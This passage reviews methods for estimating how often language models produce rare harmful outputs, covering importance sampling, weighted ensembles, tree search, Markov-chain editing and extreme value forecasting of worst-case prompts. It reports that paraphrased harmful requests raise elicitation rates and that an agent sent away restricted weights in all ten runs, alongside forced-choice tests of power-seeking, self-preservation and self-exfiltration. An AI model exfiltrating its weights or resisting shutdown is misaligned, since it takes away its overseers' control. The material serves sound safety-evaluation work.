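In symbols, the elicitation probability is

θ = Σ P(y | x) × h(y),

where h(y) is 1 if the judge flags answer y and 0 if it doesn't. Now take a second model, the proposal, that gives answer y a probability of Q(y | x). Multiplying and dividing by Q changes nothing:

θ = Σ Q(y | x) × [P(y | x) ÷ Q(y | x)] × h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over answers sampled from the proposal. To estimate it by importance sampling, the evaluator draws n answers from the proposal, has a judge label them, gives each bad answer the weight P(y | x) ÷ Q(y | x), adds up the weights and divides by n. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, and its proposal is a modified copy of the tested model that misbehaves more often.

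Both probabilities in the weight are likelihood scores for a whole answer. The answer is sampled from the proposal, so researchers don't have to guess its wording. P must be computed with the deployed decoding settings, so any answer that top-p sampling rules out has a weight of zero.

Suppose the original model blames the software in one answer in 10,000, the copy does so half the time, and every bad answer has the same weight. That weight is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. If we sample 500 answers from the copy, about 250 will be bad, and the estimate will be 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500 = 0.0001. The only error comes from variation in the count, which might be 240 or 260, so the relative standard error is about 4%. With 500 answers from the original model, the relative standard error would be about 450%, and 95% of such tests would contain no bad answers. Matching the 4% by sampling from the original model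 would take five million answers.

Real weights are never all equal. In general,

relative error = √{[(1 + c²) ÷ s − 1] ÷ n},

where s is the share of the proposal's answers that are bad and c is the standard deviation of their weights divided by the mean weight. The weight of an answer is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models build up over a long answer. Here is the same example for answers of 100 tokens, if the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently and roughly normally:

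| Standard deviation per token | Relative error from 500 samples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 570% |

In the last row, importance sampling does worse than plain sampling, even though half the samples are bad. A few answers with very large weights account for most of the total, and a typical run misses them, so its estimate is too low. The copy therefore has to misbehave often while otherwise writing much like the original. The ideal proposal would write only bad answers, each in proportion to its probability under the original. Every weight would then equal θ, and a single sample would give the exact rate, but building that proposal would require knowing θ. Angell and colleagues instead compare many candidate copies on a tenth of their queries and keep the one closest to the ideal.

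### Misbehaviour that the proposal rarely shows

The derivation divides by Q, so it fails if the original can write a bad answer that the proposal can't. Angell and colleagues rule this out by mixing some of the original's token probabilities into the proposal's. The estimate is then correct on average, but a single run can still be badly wrong.

Suppose the original gives one bad answer in 10,000, blaming the software in 6 answers per 100,000 and a colleague in 4 per 100,000. The copy blames the software half the time and a colleague once in a million answers. In 1,999 of 2,000 tests with 500 samples each, no answer blames a colleague, and the estimate is about 6 per 100,000, which is 40% too low. In the remaining test, one answer blames a colleague, and its weight of 40 raises the estimate to 8%, which is 800 times too high. The average over all tests is right, but an evaluator who runs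 only one test will almost always get the low figure.

The usual diagnostic doesn't reveal the problem. Effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights),

is the number of equally weighted bad answers that would be as informative as the ones the evaluator has. In the 1,999 tests it is about 250, which looks excellent.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* when they tried Angell and colleagues' method on TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories. They estimated how often the model writes toxic text after one particular story opening. The rate was 1.24 in 100,000 when measured with a million direct samples. About 45% of the proposal's answers were toxic, and the effective sample size was 747, which suggests an error of about 4%. But across 40 runs,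 the standard deviation of the estimates was more than twice their average.

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when an evaluator widens the definition of the behaviour after sampling. They built a proposal for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, and its estimate was within 3.2% of the reference. When they reused the samples for thresholds of 4.5, 4 and 3, the estimates were too low by 20%, 36% and 58%. An evaluator who knowingly changes the definition can build a new proposal, but one whose definition was too narrow from the start can't tell that from the samples.

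### Five models and 313 harmful requests

Angell and colleagues began by measuring how much ordinary tests miss. They put 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse them. Each model answered every request once under greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. These are the shares of requests with at least one harmful answer:

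| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Taking more samples also changed the models' ranking. With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but to more requests after about 1,000 samples.

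The right-hand column counts a request with one harmful answer in 10,000 the same as a request with 5,000, so it doesn't measure how often a model gives harmful answers. It is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. An average of one false alarm per 10,000 answers would flag 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge raises false alarms much less often than that, unless its error rate varies a lot between models.

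Angell and colleagues then compared importance sampling's estimates with the shares of harmful answers in the 10,000 samples. Most estimates from 1,000 samples agreed well with those shares, and overall importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy. They also tested sycophancy and hallucination in two models, on 20 ordinary questions each. Importance sampling was again at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

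A saving of 10 to 20 times is useful, though far below the 10,000 times in the example with equal weights. The main weakness is that the validation leaves out every request with no harmful answer in the direct samples. These are the requests for which an evaluator most needs the method, and in the test above they made up 26% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 82% for Olmo. The exclusion also distorts the comparison for rates near the limit of direct sampling. If the true rate is one in 100,000, only about one request in ten gets into the comparison, and its direct estimate is at least one in 10,000, ten times too high. So there is good evidence for the method at rates above roughly one in 1,000, some evidence around one in 10,000, and very little below that.

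An estimate of exactly zero means that the copy produced no harmful answers, or none that the original could write. The true rate may still be well above zero. Parulekar and Liu describe the same failure in a related problem, where importance sampling searches for rare inputs and often finds none that trigger the target output.

The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason first. They show how to extend it to reasoning models by computing the importance weight over the reasoning and the answer together. The formula is correct, but reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and the variation in the importance weights would grow with each token.

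### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues also found that an elicitation probability can change enormously when the prompt barely does. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. These are their estimates for two of the requests:

| Model | Request 1 | Highest of 25 paraphrases | Request 2 | Highest of 25 paraphrases |
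|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0.14 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

A figure like 5.0 × 10⁻¹² is too small to check by sampling, and some of these gaps may exist because the estimates for the original wording were too low. But new samples confirmed the general pattern. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original to 61% with the paraphrase for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B.

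A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when another user words the same request differently. Angell and colleagues use extreme value theory to combine their estimates for many prompts and predict the worst case among prompts they haven't tested.

### Sampling only the original model

Liu and colleagues use a method called weighted ensemble, which they adapted from physical simulation and which needs no proposal. The original model writes many answers in parallel, and each starts with an equal weight. At set points the software pauses and sorts the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to turn bad. It duplicates answers in small groups and drops some from large ones so that every group has about the same number, then divides each group's total weight equally among its members.

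Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished answers to the client look honest and two look evasive. After the sorting there are 50 of each. Each honest answer has a weight of 0.98 ÷ 50 = 0.0196, and each evasive one has a weight of 0.02 ÷ 50 = 0.0004. If three of the evasive answers end up blaming the software, they add 0.0012 to the estimate. The model continues 50 evasive openings instead of two, and the weights correct for the difference.

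The estimate is right on average however the software forms the groups, but a bad grouping can make it much noisier. On the toxic stories, random groups led to an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Grouping by the model's internal activations early on and by the judge's score later worked best, and needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs:

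| Type of request | 10,000 direct samples | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Importance sampling's estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, with effective sample sizes of only about 6, 5 and 1. The proposal is meant to give harmful answers more often than the original model, but for the first two types of request it gave them less often, only 2.3% and 1.9% of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that the method is hard to set up than that it fails when set up well.

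These rates are also too high to show what either method can do. Averages over five runs of plain sampling, also with 1,024 answers per run, would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. The weighted ensemble was off by 14%, 16% and 26%, so plain sampling would have done about as well or better on these requests.

### Adding up the branches of a tree

One can also try to compute the sum directly by following only the most probable tokens. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (*Refusal Is Not Robustness*, 2026) call this bounded continuation analysis. The software starts from the prompt, keeps a few of the most probable next tokens, repeats this after each of them, and stops at a fixed depth. A judge labels the text at the end of every branch, and the probabilities of the harmful branches add up to what they call harmful mass.

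This tree for the client dilemma is two tokens deep, with two options for each token. The model starts with "I" (probability 0.6) or "We" (0.3). After "I" it writes "made" (0.7) or "think" (0.2), and after "We" it writes "found" (0.5) or "made" (0.4).

| Branch | Probability |
|---|---|
| I made | 0.42 |
| I think | 0.12 |
| We found | 0.15 |
| We made | 0.12 |
| Everything discarded | 0.19 |

If the judge decides that "We found" is the start of an excuse about a software bug, the harmful mass is 0.15. Kapoor and colleagues assign the discarded probability to an "unknown" state and don't rescale the rest, so 0.15 is a lower bound and 0.15 + 0.19 = 0.34 is an upper bound. But the judge's label is a guess, because the model might have gone on to write "We found the mistake, and it was ours".

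Kapoor and colleagues used a depth of eight tokens and at most two branches per step, which gives up to 256 fragments to judge. They tested four models on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Under greedy decoding, none of the models gave a harmful answer to any request, but their harmful mass differed a hundredfold:

| Model | Harmful under greedy decoding | Harmful mass |
|---|---|---|
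| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 |

Greedy decoding clearly misses some of Mistral's behavior, but a rate of 21% isn't rare. Ten ordinary samples would show the behavior at least once about nine times out of ten. If they didn't, the judge probably flagged openings that the model goes on to abandon.

The method is poorly suited to rare behaviour. If the two leading tokens hold 90% of the probability at every step, the tree keeps only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the total after eight steps. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 responses, all of that misbehaviour could easily fall in the discarded 57%. The software makes this worse by not adding any more tokens at a step once those it has kept reach 99% of the probability. If a model gives 99.5% probability to one first token, the tree includes no other first token. If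 every continuation in the tree is then a refusal, the harmful mass is zero, whatever the other 0.5% contains.

To check the scores against behaviour, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 540 prompts per model and had a different judge label them. The rank correlation between harmful mass and the share of harmful answers was 0.72 and 0.73 for the smaller and larger Qwen models, 0.61 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. These are much higher than the near-zero correlations in the misgendering study, probably because the tree covers many wordings and the comparison uses 100 samples per prompt instead of one. However, the prompts were jailbreak attempts, which varied widely in how well they worked. The scores can separate strong attacks from weak ones but may not be precise enough to distinguish a harmful mass of 0.002 from one of 0.004 on plain requests.

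### Editing answers step by step

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a method from statistical physics that needs neither a second model nor a tree. It needs a score φ(y) that rises gradually as an answer becomes more like the rare behaviour. The aim is to sample from a tilted version of the model,

P_b(y) = P(y | x) × exp(b × φ(y)) ÷ Z_b,

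where b sets how strongly the distribution favours high scores, and Z_b makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z_b directly, so nobody can sample from this distribution in the ordinary way. The software instead builds a Markov chain, a sequence in which each answer is an edited version of the one before:

1. Pick a random point in the current answer and delete everything after it.
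2. Let the original model write a new ending.
3. If the score has risen, keep the new answer.
4. If it has fallen, keep the new answer with probability exp(b × change in score), and otherwise go back to the old one.

With b at 0.1, an edit that lowers the score from 2.26 to 0.91 has an exp(−0.135), or 87%, chance of being kept. With b at 5, the chance is about 1 in 850. After enough steps, the answers in the chain follow the tilted distribution.

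Dorman and colleagues run chains at ten increasing strengths in each direction, so that neighbouring chains overlap, and combine them with some ordinary samples. The overlaps let them estimate every Z_b together. Each answer then has the weight

w(y) = 1 ÷ Σ_k [a_k × exp(b_k × φ(y)) ÷ Z_k],

where a_k is the share of the samples that came from chain k. This is importance sampling again, with a useful difference. The model's own probabilities have cancelled, so the weight depends only on the score and doesn't fluctuate more as answers get longer. For the same reason the method needs no log-probabilities or weights from the model, although the interface has to let the evaluator supply the start of an answer.

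Dorman and colleagues tested it on TinyStories-8M, an even smaller relative of the model in the toxic-story test. One score was a readability index based on word and sentence length, so the unwanted behaviour was text too difficult for children. The other was the log-probability of the answer. From about a million samples, they estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴, which they call a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling.

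Direct sampling could not confirm a rate as small as one in 100 trillion. In 4.2 million direct samples, there were few or no examples of the most extreme text. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some estimates for the rarest text changed by nearly their whole value, so they regard those estimates as probably right to within an order of magnitude, which would still be impressive for a rate that small.

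The most serious limitation for safety work is the score. A yes-or-no judge can't guide the chain toward harmful answers, because it scores every harmless answer the same. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a gradual stand-in, such as a count of suspicious words, but the chain can then drift toward any text that raises the count. In their test, the text that a readability index scored as most difficult was mostly gibberish, including a story about a rhinoceros whose name kept repeating the syllable "ru".

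The chains can also get stuck on one extreme answer, since nearly every edit makes it less extreme. The start of an answer is especially hard to change. In a 100-token answer, only about 3% of edits redraw any of the first three tokens, and those edits discard almost everything that had raised the score. This could be a serious problem for refusals, since the first few words often determine whether a model refuses. Dorman and colleagues list applying the method to a safety measure on a larger model as future work.

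### Extrapolating from a model that misbehaves

A modified copy that misbehaves often can be useful without any weights. At every token, the software can mix the logits of the two models:

mixed logit = a × original logit + (1 − a) × copy's logit.

This gives the copy at a = 0 and the original at a = 1. The evaluator samples from mixtures where the behaviour is still common enough to count, plots the logarithm of the rate against a, and extends the line to a = 1.

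For a one-token choice between two answers, the reasoning is exact. The log-odds of the unwanted answer are the difference between the two answers' logits, so they change linearly with the original's share of the mix. Suppose the copy is equally likely to blame the software or admit the mistake, while the original's odds of blaming the software are 1 to 10,000. Each extra quarter of the original in the mix then cuts the odds tenfold, to 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and 1/10,000. An evaluator could measure the first two with 1,000 samples each and calculate the last.

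Extending a line also magnifies its errors. At the halfway point, the evaluator expects about ten bad answers in 1,000. If only five appear by chance, the measured odds are too low by a factor of two, and the extrapolated odds are too low by a factor of eight. The evaluator would see five or fewer about 7% of the time. Measuring more mixtures reduces this error, and so does measuring closer to the original, but bad answers are harder to find there.

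Complete answers involve many tokens and many wordings, so their rates may not follow a straight line. Suppose the evaluator mixes the model that blames the software in 6 answers per 100,000 and a colleague in 4 with the copy that almost never blames a colleague, and each of the three possible answers is a single token. In every mixture that the evaluator can practically measure, nearly all the bad answers blame the software. The line through these measurements is nearly straight and gives an estimate of 6 per 100,000 instead of 10, the same underestimate that importance sampling nearly always gives. The true curve bends upwards only near the original model, where bad answers are too rare to count.

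## Forecasting the worst prompts from a small test set

The methods in the previous section estimate a rate for one prompt at a time. A deployed model receives millions of different prompts, and a handful of them may account for most of the risk. An evaluator who can test only 1,000 prompts wants to know how bad the worst of the next 100,000 will be. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed forecasting this by extrapolating from the ten worst prompts in the test.

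### Three measures of risk over many prompts

They start with n prompts drawn at random from one source, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n, and define three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the largest of the n probabilities. For misuse, it measures how well the best attack works.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. It counts the prompts on which the model misbehaves routinely.
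- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output if the model answers every prompt once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n).

The worst-query risk, the share of prompts above a threshold, and the aggregate risk can differ widely. If each of 10,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no prompt comes near a threshold of 0.5, but the aggregate risk is 63%. All three depend mainly on the upper tail of the distribution of elicitation probabilities, so a forecast of the tail gives a forecast of each.

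### A line through the ten worst prompts

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and one in 10,000 has a score of −2.22. The score can be any number, and every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so extrapolating it can't produce an impossible forecast.

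Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. The method assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Only one prompt in n scores above the level ψ_n, so S(ψ_n) = 1/n. Substituting this gives −log n = aψ_n + b, and therefore

ψ_n = −(log n + b) ÷ a.

To get back to a probability, note that −log p = exp(−ψ), so

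−log p_n = exp(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Because a is negative, −log p_n shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 versions of the client dilemma. The top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% reach 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast keeps multiplying by two thirds:

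| Share of prompts | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| Top 0.01% | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| Top 0.001% | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| Top 0.0001% | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 prompts is therefore about 1.7%. A simpler extrapolation, multiplying p itself by 100 at each step, would give 100% for the top 0.001% and 10,000% for the next row. The paper's formula for ψ_n has the opposite sign on b, which would turn the 1.7% into 99.6%. This must be a misprint, because forecasts that far off would produce much larger errors than the paper reports.

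The same line gives the other two measures. The behaviour frequency for a 10% threshold is about one prompt in 2.6 million, the point where the line passes 10%. The aggregate risk is about 12% for 100,000 prompts and 74% for a million, even though the worst prompt in the million would probably produce the behaviour only about 6.5% of the time.

### Why the tail might be straight

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an exponentially falling tail, where the logarithm of S(ψ) is a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose this distribution partly by analogy with the scaling laws of training, in which a model's loss falls as a power of the computation used. Taking the best of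 n prompts is a weak kind of optimisation, so they suggest that −log p might fall as a power of n, though this analogy doesn't prove that the method works.

Choosing a Gumbel line means that the forecast always approaches 100% as n grows. In the example, the line implies that one prompt in 2.4 billion would make the model misbehave more than half the time. If no wording of the dilemma could push the rate above 1%, the scores would have a ceiling and would need a different type of extreme value distribution. The ten worst prompts of 1,000 may look much the same with or without such a ceiling. Jones and colleagues list testing the fit of each type as future work.

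Extrapolation also magnifies small errors in the fit. With 1,000 test prompts, the ten highest scores span a tenfold range, from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. A forecast for 100,000 prompts extends the line another hundredfold. In the example, the forecast would be 0.3% if the top 0.1% had reached 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, and 6.4% if it had reached 10⁻³·⁵.

No fit can forecast the worst prompts if they are of a kind that the test doesn't contain. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 includes a phrase that makes the model lie 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including no such prompt, and the results on the other prompts wouldn't reveal the phrase's effect.

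### Three proxies for misuse

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues needed many elicitation probabilities. They chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about biological agents, and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts for each, aimed at getting a particular piece of information. They removed prompts that already contained the keyword of the answer. They then measured the risk in three ways:

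| Proxy | Work per prompt | Cost in validity |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one fixed answer | One pass | Understates the behaviour, because it misses every other wording |
| Probability of the keyword after the start of that answer | One pass | Assumes the attacker can write the start of the model's answer |
| Share of sampled answers that contain the keyword | 100 to 500 answers | Counts a refusal or a wrong answer that mentions the keyword, and misses a useful answer without it |

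The tests compare each forecast with the same proxy measured on more prompts, so they can show that the proxy's tail is regular enough to extrapolate, but not that the proxy measures misuse.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the experiments used the two proxies that take one pass, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Jones and colleagues divided the prompts into small test sets, mostly of 100 to 1,000, and large simulated deployments of at least 10,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, which they call the log-normal method. These are the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

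| Forecast | Proxy | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Fixed answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | Keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | Fixed answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average, so the method was usually fairly accurate but sometimes far off. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error by 0.68 for the line and by only 0.08 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

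The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time. In a separate experiment on choosing which model should write the attacks, the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. This would happen if the tail were normal, because a normal distribution's tail falls faster and faster, so a straight line fitted near the top 1% would overshoot by more the further it was extended. The real tail may therefore lie between the two assumptions.

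In that experiment, the forecasts were used to choose between many cheap prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and fewer, better ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They are accurate enough to save some computation, but not to certify a model.

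### Forecasts from sampled answers

The smaller test with real sampling is closer to what an evaluator wants to know. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 answers if fewer than ten prompts had produced the keyword. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 1,000 to 10,000 prompts was to produce the keyword. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. As a difference in probability, it was 0.172 according to the main text and 0.12 according to the appendix. Assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst one in the test gave errors of 0.47 powers of ten and 0.29 in probability.

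This error is a tenth of the 1.7 for fixed answers, but the task was easier. The deployments were smaller, and the lowest nonzero sampled rate is one in 500, which leaves much less room for error. Jones and colleagues also looked at cases where a deployment prompt had a rate above 50% but no test prompt did. Their forecast was above 50% in 75% of these cases. This is useful, but a method that always forecast above 50% would score 100%, and they don't report how often their forecasts were false alarms.

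Sampling also biases the estimates for the top-ranked prompts upward. Suppose all 1,000 test prompts have the same elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the evaluator samples 100 answers to each. By chance, about five prompts will produce two or more bad answers, and about 90 will produce one. The ten "worst" prompts will then seem to have rates of 1% or 2%, and a line fitted to them will rise even though the true distribution has no tail. The evaluator could detect this error by sampling new answers to those ten prompts. When the true rates are far below one in 500, sampling provides nothing to fit, and the forecast needs likelihood scores or importance sampling over outputs.

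### Multiple-choice tests of misaligned actions

Jones and colleagues applied the same method to a propensity, with nobody attacking the model. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, by combining 21 fields of work with 15 tones and several levels of detail. Under each system prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given forced-choice questions with two answers, one of them misaligned. Of these, 41 were about power-seeking, 33 about self-preservation (avoiding shutdown) and 33 about self-exfiltration (copying its weights or other important information elsewhere). In one, a government agency asks whether the model would rather analyse data for existing policies or create new ones from scratch, and choosing to create new ones counts as power-seeking. The elicitation probability is the probability the model gives to the letter of the misaligned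 answer.

The line's forecasts of the highest probability on each question were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Its advantage was much smaller on the questions that need a forecast, those where no test prompt had pushed the misaligned answer above 50%. The errors there were 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the baseline. For averages and other combinations of ten questions of the same type, the two methods did about equally well. The line was far better at forecasting how many system prompts would make the misaligned answer the more probable one, with an error of 1.05 powers of ten compared with 4.10 for the baseline.

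Jones and colleagues warn that the questions are few and synthetic, and that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what the model does with open-ended prompts. The second concern is a serious one, because the agent sent away restricted weights in all ten runs after giving the corresponding letter a probability below 0.001. The forecasts also hold each question fixed and vary only the system prompt, so they estimate how far an unusual job description could shift the answer to a known dilemma but do not cover dilemmas that nobody has written.

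### Random inputs to small models

Wu and Hilton studied a simpler version of the problem, with rates as low as one in a billion. Under greedy decoding, each random prompt either produces the target token or doesn't, so they estimated a behaviour frequency.

The prompts came from eight artificial sources, which produced text such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. Each token was drawn independently. The models had one, two or four layers. Each method could run a model about 65,000 times per estimate, which is too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets.

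Two of the methods search for prompts that trigger the target. One samples tokens more often at each position if they tend to raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the logit, so it can find tokens that trigger the target only in combination. Both then reweight the prompts they find, as in importance sampling over outputs.

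The other two methods model the network's activations without searching for prompts that trigger the target. The better of them records the final activations for 65,000 random prompts and splits each into the part along a direction that strongly favours the target and the remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder to make about four billion synthetic activations, and counts how many would produce the target.

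Suppose the target requires both parts to be unusual, and each is unusual in one prompt in 1,000. Among 65,000 prompts, about 65 have an unusual first part and about 65 have an unusual second part, but probably none has both. Pairing first parts with second parts across all the prompts gives the right answer of one in a million if the two parts are independent. If the unusual parts never occur together in real prompts, the true rate is zero, but the method's estimate is still one in a million.

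The search methods did best in the original comparison. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the random walk, 1.92 for the other search, 2.16 for paired activations and 2.62 for guessing the same rate for every token. A tenfold overestimate has a loss of 1.4, so even the random walk was not very precise.

Wu and Hilton remained more interested in modelling activations, because a search fails when triggering prompts are too hard to find. The Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate the share of inputs that do by treating the output as random.

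### What the 2026 re-evaluation changed

The original ranking depended on the curve that Wu and Hilton fitted to the true rates. The searches often found no triggering prompt and returned an estimate of exactly zero, which has an infinite loss. The curve corrected these zeros to a small positive number.

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates instead, with a loss that stays finite at zero. They also fixed a bug in the code for paired activations, which improved its results. (Wu and Hilton had mentioned minor bugs in the same part of the code and didn't expect them to matter.) The ranking on the four-layer model reversed:

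| Method | Loss after correction (Wu and Hilton) | Loss of raw estimates (Parulekar and Liu) |
|---|---|---|
| Search by random walk | 1.48 | 380 |
| Search by reweighting tokens | 1.92 | 707 |
| Paired activations | 2.16 | 47 |
| Splitting in activation space | not tested | 28 |

The two columns use different scales, so only the order within each is meaningful. On average, both activation methods also beat both searches on the smaller models. The size of the gap depends on the choice of how heavily the new loss penalises a zero. An evaluator whose search found nothing would sensibly report "too rare to find" rather than a rate of zero. But the raw comparison is closer to real use, because people who need these estimates don't have the true rates.

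The last row is Parulekar and Liu's own method. It starts with 2,000 activations, keeps the 40% closest to producing the target, copies these to get back to 2,000, and randomly moves the copies to plausible positions nearby. It repeats this until the activations produce the target, then estimates the probability by multiplying together the shares kept in each round. Fifteen rounds at 40% give a probability of about one in a million.

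Paired activations tend to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens, so they do better than the splitting method when the loss heavily penalizes underestimates. Under such a loss, they did better on all three models, and on the largest their loss was 857, compared with 4,547 for the splitting method. They are also 300 to 400 times faster.

Like Jones and colleagues, the splitting method has to assume a shape for the tail, and it moves activations around under a fitted heavy-tailed distribution. In a small test on 12 tokens with hexadecimal prompts, it underestimated the probabilities of 8% of the tokens by a factor of 1,000 or more. With a normal distribution instead, it did so for 92%. The method may also reach activations that don't correspond to any text.

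The true rates are uncertain too. If a target appears once in a billion samples, Wu and Hilton's four billion samples contain only about four examples of it, so the estimated rate has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest examples, the splitting method no longer consistently beat paired activations under the symmetric loss. Nobody has yet shown that either ranking holds for large models or ordinary prompts. The Alignment Research Center points out that a filter could easily block a single unwanted token, whereas worrying behaviours take many tokens or actions.

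### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

All these forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and guarantee it by drawing both sets from one pool. Angell and colleagues also split a single pool of prompts for their check on unseen paraphrases. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which trains agents so that extreme value forecasts of their worst case hold, randomly divides one set of tasks into a small set for fitting and a large "deployment" set. These experiments test whether forecasts hold when the number of prompts changes, but they don't test whether forecasts hold when people ask for different things.

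Some changes in the mix of prompts between test and deployment make the forecast only slightly less accurate. Suppose every prompt in the dangerous tail of the client example is of one kind, and that kind is ten times as common in deployment as in the test. The worst of 100,000 deployment prompts then corresponds to the worst of a million test prompts, and the forecast rises from 1.7% to 6.5%. An evaluator who knows roughly how the mix will change can correct for this by adding log 10 to b.

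A new kind of prompt can also change the slope. If −log p halved with every tenfold increase, instead of falling by a third, the top 0.001% would reach 18%. Attackers are likely to cause such changes because they improve prompts that nearly worked instead of drawing prompts at random. They also share their successes, so one prompt may arrive thousands of times. At an elicitation probability of 1.7%, 200 attempts with the same prompt have a 97% chance of producing the behaviour at least once.

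There is a general limit on how much a shift can matter. If no prompt is more than K times as common in deployment as in the test distribution, then

average rate in deployment ≤ K × average rate in the test.

This is a reason to estimate very small rates. If the test rate is one in a billion, the deployment rate is at most 0.1% as long as K is no more than a million. But K grows quickly with the length of the prompt. If each of 30 independent tokens can be twice as common in deployment, K is 2³⁰, or about a billion, and the same test rate no longer puts any limit on the deployment rate.

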